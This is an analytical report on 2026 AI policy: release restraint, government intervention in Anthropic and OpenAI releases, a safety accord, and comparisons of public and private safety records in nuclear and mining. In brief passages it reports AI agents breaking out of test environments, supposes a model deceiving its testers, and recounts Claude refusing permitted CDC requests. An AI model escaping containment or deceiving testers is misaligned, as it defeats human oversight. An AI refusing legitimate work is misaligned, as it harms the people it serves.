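The pattern suggests that firms mostly give away models they couldn't sell for much. Users still benefit, and the benefit lasts longer than that of a leader's cheap subscription. But Liang's promise, like the Chinese government's offers to share, will be properly tested only if DeepSeek takes the lead and could earn billions by keeping its best model closed.

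Open-weight models also limit how long a leader can keep a capability from others by holding back its own model. Open-weight developers match public models in about 93 days. At that pace, they would have matched Mythos and ended Glasswing's head start around 9 July. The real gap in hacking ability may be longer, since Chinese models do worse on some private tests than on public ones. Once somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model, anyone with enough computers can run it and remove its safeguards.

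### Calls to slow down together

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made the first large public appeal of the summer in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him.

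In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators in. The government could block dangerous training runs. A developer that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would let companies keep selling AI.

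The wait targets internal deployment, where the race could speed up most. If a developer's software doubles in efficiency every two months, a complete halt of 60 days leaves it half as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and a halt of 90 days leaves it about 35% as efficient. If efficiency doubles every six months, those figures are about 79% and 71%. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. But waiting sets a company back further as research accelerates, so the temptation to skip the wait would be strongest when the wait was most important.

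A developer that stopped alone for 90 days could lose almost all of a 93-day lead, which is the main reason companies say they cannot slow down alone. If every developer stopped, their order would stay the same, but rivals that privately agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. Legislation would solve both problems within the United States, though Chinese developers would be free to continue unless China adopted a similar rule.

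David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He has a point, because a wait that preserves everyone's position appeals most to whoever is ahead, and large companies can most easily afford evaluators. But Anthropic would lose more than most companies by waiting, since it has told investors that its research is already accelerating sharply.

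The companies' conduct shows that "cannot" is too strong. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for their rivals, and neither company collapsed. But they have not shown that they can stop research for long. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Times report, states that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. Yet at the start of September OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model, so it had paused only some of its work.

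### Restraint, preparation or marketing

Google restricted Argon mostly to prepare it as a product. The company was late, said from the start that a public release was coming, and then offered a discount to win customers. The safety stage may have been sincere, but Google gave up too little for it to be strong evidence of that.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos looks more like real restraint, at least over hacking. The hazard was specific, the partners could check the flaws themselves, and the public version was still refusing some requests from paying users months later. Anthropic also gained publicity and time to make the model cheaper, so the restraint may have cost it little overall. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the costliest decision for a single product, though it is hard to separate from quality control. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure at the time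 and might not have done the same in a quieter year.

Records that companies already hold could largely settle why they released or held back a model. A release standard written before the tests would show whether safety results decided the release. Sales forecasts and chip allocations would show what a delay cost and whether the company could have served the model to the public. Records of internal use matter even more, because a company may withhold a model from customers as too dangerous but let it work freely on the next model. That protects the public from misuse, but the company still takes the other risks itself.

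Outsiders can also use the timing of a release to infer why a company held a model back. A company that is preparing a product will release it once it is cheap and polished. One that is worried about hacking will wait until defenders have repaired their software or the model's safeguards work. If a company had restricted a model but releases it within days of a rival's equivalent, with no new safeguards, its restraint probably depended on having a lead.

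## How the US government used its hold over AI access in 2026

In 2026 the US government had a say in some of the companies' release decisions. It owns no frontier model, but it buys AI, controls exports and can seriously damage a company that refuses its demands. It used this power on Anthropic and, more gently, on OpenAI. Its demands, and the decisions it left to the companies, are the best public evidence of what a security state wants from an AI lead.

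### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these versions allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

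In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, terms that Hegseth's January memo later demanded of every supplier. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled them, that Claude could not yet be trusted with autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

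Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

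Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He cited a law that Congress had written to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. As of September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

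Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Their main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about what Anthropic took in every day and a half at its May revenue rate. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, and Anthropic told the courts that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

#### What the Pentagon feared

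Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that it wanted to approve military operations, and that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its contract allowed. He also complained that the company was becoming more hostile in the press.

The lawsuit dispelled the fear of remote sabotage. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To change anything, it would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The complaint about Anthropic approving operations had a stronger basis. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Commanders would not want to make that call during an attack.

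The government made a better argument at a hearing in May. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon will want the next Claude as well as the current one, and testing may not reveal everything a company has trained a model to refuse. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice, but a similar refusal could do harm in a war.

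Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't both embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that used Claude only for payroll should have had to stop.

Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using it.

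#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down the designation and the ban on contractors, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

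The judges in the majority had also stressed that Claude is unpredictable. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If opacity alone justified blacklisting a supplier, the Pentagon would have to blacklist all its AI suppliers, because every comparable model is also opaque. The government also conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals.

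Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

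The Pentagon gave up a model its own secretary had praised rather than accept two limits on its use. That suggests it valued freedom of action above having every good model, but it lost little by doing so. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the NSA, which is part of the same department, later used Mythos.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic's warning in April about Mythos's skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials in Washington. In June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Officials began intervening in particular releases before they had worked out the framework's details.

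The US government started with Anthropic. Around 12 June, days after the company unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, probably because many foreign nationals live and work in the United States and it had no quick way to identify them among its users. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

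OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but only for about 20 customers whom the government had approved. Altman had told his staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the government's request to conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and says the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, although it judged that Sol did not cross its risk threshold, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

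Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." By mid-July the government had a more regular process, a scheme called Gold Eagle, for deciding who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

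Sol and Fable were both open to the public before GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so the restriction on Sol lasted at most 11 weeks. Only selected users could get the full Mythos. This is close to the division Anthropic had chosen before the government stepped in. The main difference is that officials gained a say in who the selected users are.

### Safety rules that companies enforce themselves

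The government was much less demanding about how companies train and test their models. After AI agents broke out of several companies' test environments, the White House worked with the industry on safety measures that it did not make public, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 5 August 2026). Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is sensible because published safeguards are easier to get around, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures work.

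On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that models don't break into other systems.
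2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord covers models in training, so it reaches systems that the June vetting of public releases would have missed. But none of the layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the auditor reports to the company's board, which has to consider shareholders' interests. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

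The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino, so they may end up writing the rules their auditors judge them by. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Trump has also reportedly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. If so, he has left American companies with their best excuse for not slowing down, which is that a foreign rival would carry on without them.

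### Caution, advantage or a feud

Fear of cyberattacks explains much of what happened in June. The request to OpenAI came partly from the office responsible for national cybersecurity, and cyber defenders got Mythos 5 back before anyone else. The government restricted Sol even though OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and had signed a contract with it. The same fear is consistent with restoring Mythos while leaving the less powerful Fable offline, since Mythos went only to vetted users and Fable would have gone to everyone.

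This explanation works less well for the rule on foreign nationals, because American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can, and a Canadian hospital also has software to repair. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Fable had a factual basis.

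A government trying to preserve a national advantage would hardly have limited Sol to about 20 customers. It would have had reason to exclude foreigners, but the limit also kept the model from nearly every American business. The same administration encourages American developers to publish open-weight models and has loosened its controls on chips, neither of which would help keep the technology in the country.

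Hostility to Anthropic best explains the February designation, especially the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Hostility may also have affected the June decisions, since Anthropic had to withdraw two models it had already launched, while OpenAI could at least begin with a small group. Sacks blamed Amodei for frightening officials, though he admitted there was "some truth" in the warning about Mythos. But hostility to Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI faced restrictions at all, or why officials kept seeking Anthropic's help.

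The government probably acted for a mix of reasons: the Pentagon was angry at a supplier that had publicly defied it, cybersecurity officials were worried about hackers, and the Commerce Department used the export-control approach it knew, which sorts people by nationality. In 2026 one part of the American government was expelling Anthropic while others were asking for its newest model, whereas the race models treat a state as one decision-maker. The Commerce Department's evidence against Fable and the criteria for approving Sol's customers would show how much each reason mattered. OpenAI had not named any of the approved customers when it announced Sol.

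### What the state did with its power

The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude to kill autonomously, a role that Anthropic said the model could not perform reliably. The demand shows a high tolerance for risk, but it does not amount to reckless deployment, because there is no public evidence that the armed forces then used Claude in this way.

Less than a year after the Action Plan offered allies the full range of American AI, the Commerce Department shut foreigners out of two of the best models. Few foreign customers could have come to depend on those models in a few days, but Britain and the EU, which already wanted to rely less on American AI, could see how quickly Washington might cut them off.

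The US government did not hide the models, which the companies had already announced. It was more secretive about its own role, including the August safety measures, and the public knows little about how the NSA uses Mythos.

To the government's credit, the June restrictions slowed the spread of models that officials thought dangerous. But the companies and their customers bore most of the burden, and the government gave up very little. Its own agencies could use Mythos while the public could not, and no known government action in June stopped a company from using a new model internally to build the next one.

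### Why other states might act differently

All of this happened under one administration in a single year, and the president conducted part of the dispute on social media. Biden's 2024 memorandum was more cautious, so the US government might have behaved differently under another president.

The record also exists partly because Anthropic could sue, and its lawsuit made Michael's memo and emails public. In a country without independent courts, a ministry could make the same demand in private, the company could agree, and outsiders might never learn of the disagreement. A year without public disputes in China would therefore not mean that the Chinese state had asked its developers for less.

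The American government also did not own the models involved. A state that built its own frontier AI would have no supplier to limit its use, and delaying a model would mean delaying its own project. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how such a state would behave.

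## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators' safety

Researchers can compare the safety of public and private owners across thousands of power plants, hospitals, waterworks and coal mines, because governments and companies both own such facilities, often under the same safety rules. They can't make this comparison for frontier AI models, because no government owns one.

### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

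The broadest comparison is Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). It uses federal records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

Konisky and Teodoro used regression to estimate the effect of ownership among facilities that were alike in other measured ways, because a raw comparison would be unfair if, say, public hospitals tended to be in poorer places. For air pollution, they controlled for whether a site was a major polluter, whether it was a hospital or a power plant, and its earlier violations, inspections and penalties. For water, they controlled for the source of the supply and the utility's size and approximate age. Both analyses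 also controlled for the year, the state, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation in a year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely |
| Health violations of drinking-water law | 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations of drinking-water law | 29% more |
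| Any penalty or warning after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely (could be chance) |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely (could be chance) |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so a 20% increase means about one more violator in every hundred facilities. The clean-air result also depends on the type of facility. When Konisky and Teodoro included large sources of air pollution from every industry, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

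The gap between public and private utilities was widest for monitoring violations, which are failures to test water on time or to tell the public about a problem. Konisky and Teodoro think these failures are better evidence about ownership than health violations are. A polluted river can cause a health violation whoever owns the waterworks, but managers are responsible for taking the samples.

#### Why governments are hard to punish

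Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder than companies do to obey the rules, and have less to lose by breaking them. A company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or find the money elsewhere. A company that breaks the rules may lose customers and investors, but a public agency has few competitors and seldom closes.

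Regulators also have less power over other governments. If a regulator fines a public waterworks, the people it is trying to protect pay the fine. It can't close a town's only water supply, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

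The evidence for the theory's second part is thinner. Of the three differences in punishment, only the one in fines was statistically significant. The records also don't show why regulators held back, and tight budgets might explain the extra violations even if regulators treated everyone alike. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes one of the two researchers as saying that privatisation is "not the only solution". Governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

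If the theory is right, a security state with its own AI would be harder to regulate than a waterworks, because its regulator would depend on it for protection and might not have clearance to see the violations.

### Reactors sold to competitive owners

From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman used the sales to test whether they did in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

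Hausman's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at the reactors sold with the change at the others over the same years. Suppose unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the unsold ones. The drops are 0.5 and 0.3, so only the difference of 0.2 counts as an effect of the sale. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

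In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) lists four measures of safety: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the reactors that were sold, relative to those that were not. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but Hausman found no sign that safety had worsened.

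#### Why longer running hours can reward safety

The new owners also ran their reactors more. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because outages became shorter. More hours of operation might have meant more accidents, but the profit from those hours also gave owners a reason to prevent accidents. Picker's (2011) summary of the research, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from each extra hour at a typical plant at about $120,000.

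At that rate, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner about $86 million. If a $1 million repair lowers the chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points, it saves $4.3 million on average, so a profit-seeking owner makes the repair. Under the old system, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so customers bore much of the cost of an outage and the utility had less reason to prevent one.

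The same $120,000 an hour can tempt an owner to keep running a reactor with a doubtful part. Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman adds that profit alone gives owners too little reason to be careful, because their liability for a catastrophe is limited, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

An AI company has a similar incentive to prevent faults that interrupt its sales. But while a reactor shutdown stops revenue at once, a company can keep earning money from a model that deceives its testers until someone notices.

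#### Doubts about the result

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the estimated benefit of selling a reactor was much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009, it could have been due to chance. Their result weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but it does not show that competition made them more dangerous. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

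The increase in output is better established, since *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) replicated it. Karney also describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities, so the reactors mostly passed from one private owner to another. The sales therefore test competition between private companies and reveal little about how a state would run a reactor.

Incentives can also change while the owner stays the same. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites research on Indian states that handed their coal-fired power plants to separate state-owned companies with more independence. Unplanned outages fell by 25%. Outages measure reliability, so this doesn't prove that the plants became safer, but it suggests that management can matter as much as ownership.

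### Death rates in Chinese coal mines

In China's coal industry, state mines had the better safety record. By official figures, large state mines had roughly one death per million tonnes of coal in 2005, while small township mines had more than five. According to a U.S. congressional hearing record (2005), over 6,000 miners died in 2003, and the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but "virtually no control over small, private mines", where most fatal accidents happened.

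Size and equipment explain much of the difference. According to *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths*, from 1990 to 2010 small local mines usually relied on blasting or limited machinery, while most large state mines were fully mechanised and better managed. Many township mines also formally belonged to villages or local governments, so the comparison is as much between large and small mines as between public and private ones.

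*Multi-dimensional safety risk assessment on coal mines under the profitability dilemma* describes a province in south-east China where state ownership did not bring large, modern mines. The province's seven state mines had an average capacity of 387,000 tonnes a year, compared with 86,700 tonnes for its 24 private mines and 1.18 million tonnes for mines nationally. Only one of the seven had a mechanised coal face. In 2020 the province produced 0.08% of China's coal but had 2.2% of its coal-mining deaths, or about 27 times the national number of deaths per tonne. That rate is based on only a handful of deaths, and the province's coal seams are difficult to mine. The state mines had more than half of the province's capacity, so private ownership is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

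The whole industry later became much safer. *Variance Analysis in China’s Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining* reports that annual deaths fell from 6,458 to 191 over nearly 20 years and that the death rate has been below 0.1 per million tonnes since 2018. This 97% fall in deaths is much larger than the gap between state and township mines in 2005.

Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost impossible that the official figures hide a failure to improve. Wright attributes some of the progress to economic development and changes in the labour market, but considers state policy central to its speed and size. That policy included phasing out small, outdated mines. One south-eastern province had 885 coal mines in 2005 and 31 in 2020. The Chinese state may therefore have saved more lives by regulating and closing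 mines than by owning them.

### Newer studies of privatisation

Evidence from Polish forestry also favours public ownership. *The Influence of the Privatization Process on Accident Rates* (Grzywiński, Skonieczna and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,626 accidents between 1990 and 2017, 236 of them fatal. The rate of fatal accidents was twice as high in private companies as in the public sector, and the industry-wide rate was about 64% higher after the main period of privatisation than during it. Private contractors may have taken over the most dangerous work, such as felling trees, in which case ownership would not explain the whole difference.

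Meanwhile, the rate of non-fatal accidents fell, possibly because employers can leave a minor injury unreported much more easily than a death. Someone looking only at non-fatal accidents would have thought the forests were getting safer, even though the death rate was rising.

Research on Britain is less conclusive. *Privatization and Multi-Fatality Disasters* finds evidence of harm in particular industries, including the railways, but calls some of the analyses inconclusive. British privatisation generally came with deregulation, so their effects are hard to separate.

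Reviews of privatisation and health are also inconclusive. *Going upstream*, which summarises earlier reviews, reports modest evidence that employees' wellbeing declined after privatisation and inconsistent evidence on other aspects of their health. *Privatisation of government services in Australia* (Anaf, Freeman and Baum, 2024) describes the effects on health as under-researched. The newer work weakens the case that either kind of owner is safer in general.

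### Regulators and political protection

Political protection weakened safety enforcement against American public agencies, which had allies in legislatures, and against Chinese mine owners, who had allies in local government. China Labour Bulletin's *Bone and Blood* describes a "tangled web of collusion" between the mine owners and the local officials Beijing relied on to enforce its rules. A private AI company might enjoy similar protection if a government depended on it.

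American nuclear operators are under closer supervision, both from the government regulator and from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that the industry sponsors. Wolak and Taylor credit the institute with monitoring plants thoroughly and giving them strong incentives to reduce risk. They also warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between safety and companies' finances, which may require changes to the rules.

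The US government's nuclear weapons sites have weaker outside oversight than private reactors, whose regulator can shut them down. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to give the energy secretary advice and recommendations about safety at the weapons sites. The board is independent but, like the department it advises, belongs to the executive branch.

These cases support the idea that an independent regulator matters more than the type of owner, but none of the studies tests it directly. Both groups of reactors in Hausman's comparison, those that changed hands and those that didn't, had the same national regulator, so it can't show what would have happened without one. In China, enforcement improved as the country grew richer and its mines grew bigger. The data on American fines come closest to a direct test, and they show regulators punished public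 owners less in one respect.

### What ownership statistics can miss

Owners don't acquire facilities at random. Governments often provide services that companies find unprofitable, such as hospitals for poor patients, and may have to do so in worse conditions. Konisky and Teodoro could adjust for local poverty but not for every difficulty a public hospital faces. The reactor sales are less affected by this problem, because many followed a state's decision to deregulate its whole electricity market, regardless of any particular reactor's condition.

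Careful reporting can also make a safe operator look dangerous. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* notes that French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which the authorities classify 600 to 800 as significant for safety. Almost none appear in the international database of nuclear events. Anyone who compared France's full records with another country's short list would be badly misled.

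Konisky and Teodoro faced a similar problem with drinking water. A 2011 government audit found that states did not report all violations, though it found no systematic bias. If there was any bias, they think it probably hid violations by public utilities, which would make the true gap between public and private utilities larger than the one they measured.

The most serious limitation is that these comparisons can miss a large increase in the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an ordinary reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and selling it doubles the risk. Fifty sold reactors would then have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, compared with about 5% if the sale had made no difference. Researchers would most likely see no catastrophe in either case, so they could not tell that the risk had doubled.

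They therefore count fires, malfunctions and missed tests, and assume that an operator with fewer of these is less likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable when these problems and disasters have the same causes, such as poor maintenance. It is less reliable when a disaster comes from a rare combination of faults, or from a decision by senior managers that never appears in routine records.

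## Accidents and secrecy in military and commercial operation of hazardous technology

Disasters are too rare for us to learn much about them from statistics, but investigators have reconstructed the famous ones in detail. Comparing similar accidents under different owners shows who was in a hurry, who could have stopped the work and how long the public waited for the truth. These comparisons overrepresent failures, because plants where nothing went wrong are rarely investigated.

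### Plutonium plants and power stations

On 2 December 1949 the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission deliberately released radioactive gas from the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect a Soviet plutonium plant from the air. To imitate hasty Soviet methods, Hanford's staff processed fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and did not use the scrubbers that cleaned the waste gas. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the release at about 7,800 curies of radioactive iodine, roughly twice the predicted amount. The wind shifted, blew the gas over populated areas and spoiled much of the experiment.

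General Electric, the contractor at Hanford, had a health division with day-to-day authority over when to process fuel, so somebody could in principle have refused. Two contractor officials later gave different accounts. One remembered the contractor approving the weather conditions. The other said the Air Force had decided to go ahead although the Atomic Energy Commission had not wanted to.

This "Green Run" accounted for only about 1.1% of the iodine Hanford released between 1944 and 1949. The rest came mostly from rushed plutonium production. In 1945 the plant released over 45,000 curies a month, so each month's release was nearly six times that of the entire Green Run. Most exposed people got most of their dose from milk, according to CDC's *HTDS Guide*, but scientists in the 1940s had not yet recognised that danger.

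| Case | Pressure for speed | Who could stop the work | Harm | How long the truth stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1949 (US military) | Fear of Soviet bombs | Contractor's health staff, the Commission and the Air Force | Iodine over farms and towns; nobody estimated doses at the time | Almost 40 years |
| Mayak, 1957 (Soviet military) | Race to build bombs | Managers under the weapons ministry | Over 10,000 people evacuated; deaths unknown | About 32 years |
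| Windscale, 1957 (British military) | Race to build a hydrogen bomb | Site managers under an authority that policed itself | About 100 eventual deaths by one official estimate, which later studies dispute | About a day for the fire; 30 years for the full inquiry report |
| Chernobyl, 1986 (Soviet civilian) | An overdue test, delayed by demand for electricity | Shift staff and plant managers | About 30 early deaths; thousands more by disputed estimates | Almost three days for the accident; about five years for the full role of the design |
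| Three Mile Island, 1979 (US company) | Ordinary pressure to generate power | Operators, the company and an independent regulator | Partial meltdown; no detectable deaths | Hours for the accident; years for the extent of the melting, which nobody yet knew |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Japanese company) | Cost of better sea defences | The company and a regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | About 150,000 people evacuated; the evacuation killed far more people than radiation | Two months for the meltdowns |

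The accidents at Mayak and Windscale happened less than two weeks apart, at plants that made plutonium for bombs. A waste tank exploded at Mayak after its cooling failed, and a reactor caught fire at Windscale. Filters on Windscale's chimneys, which the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on despite colleagues' mockery, caught much of the radioactivity. The British government destroyed milk from farms over hundreds of square kilometres, so it could hardly have hidden the fire. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report on its causes, partly because he wanted the United States to share its nuclear secrets with Britain.

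The Soviet government did not admit the Mayak explosion until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in 1976, but American scientists thought a series of minor incidents was more likely. Soviet files later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth, as Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts. The CIA had collected reports of the disaster since about 1959 but also kept them secret, so American engineers who stored similar waste missed a chance to learn from the explosion.

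Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but the Soviet state treated its reactor design almost as a military secret. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986 they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. Moscow announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. At first, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators.

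Companies without military secrets can also fail to pass on a warning. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and its operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly to share such lessons.

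In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could rise above 15 metres. The plant's defences were designed for less than 6. Managers asked for further study instead of building a wall. A parliamentary inquiry later called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. In 2016 TEPCO admitted that its president at the time of the accident had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

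### Two nuclear navies

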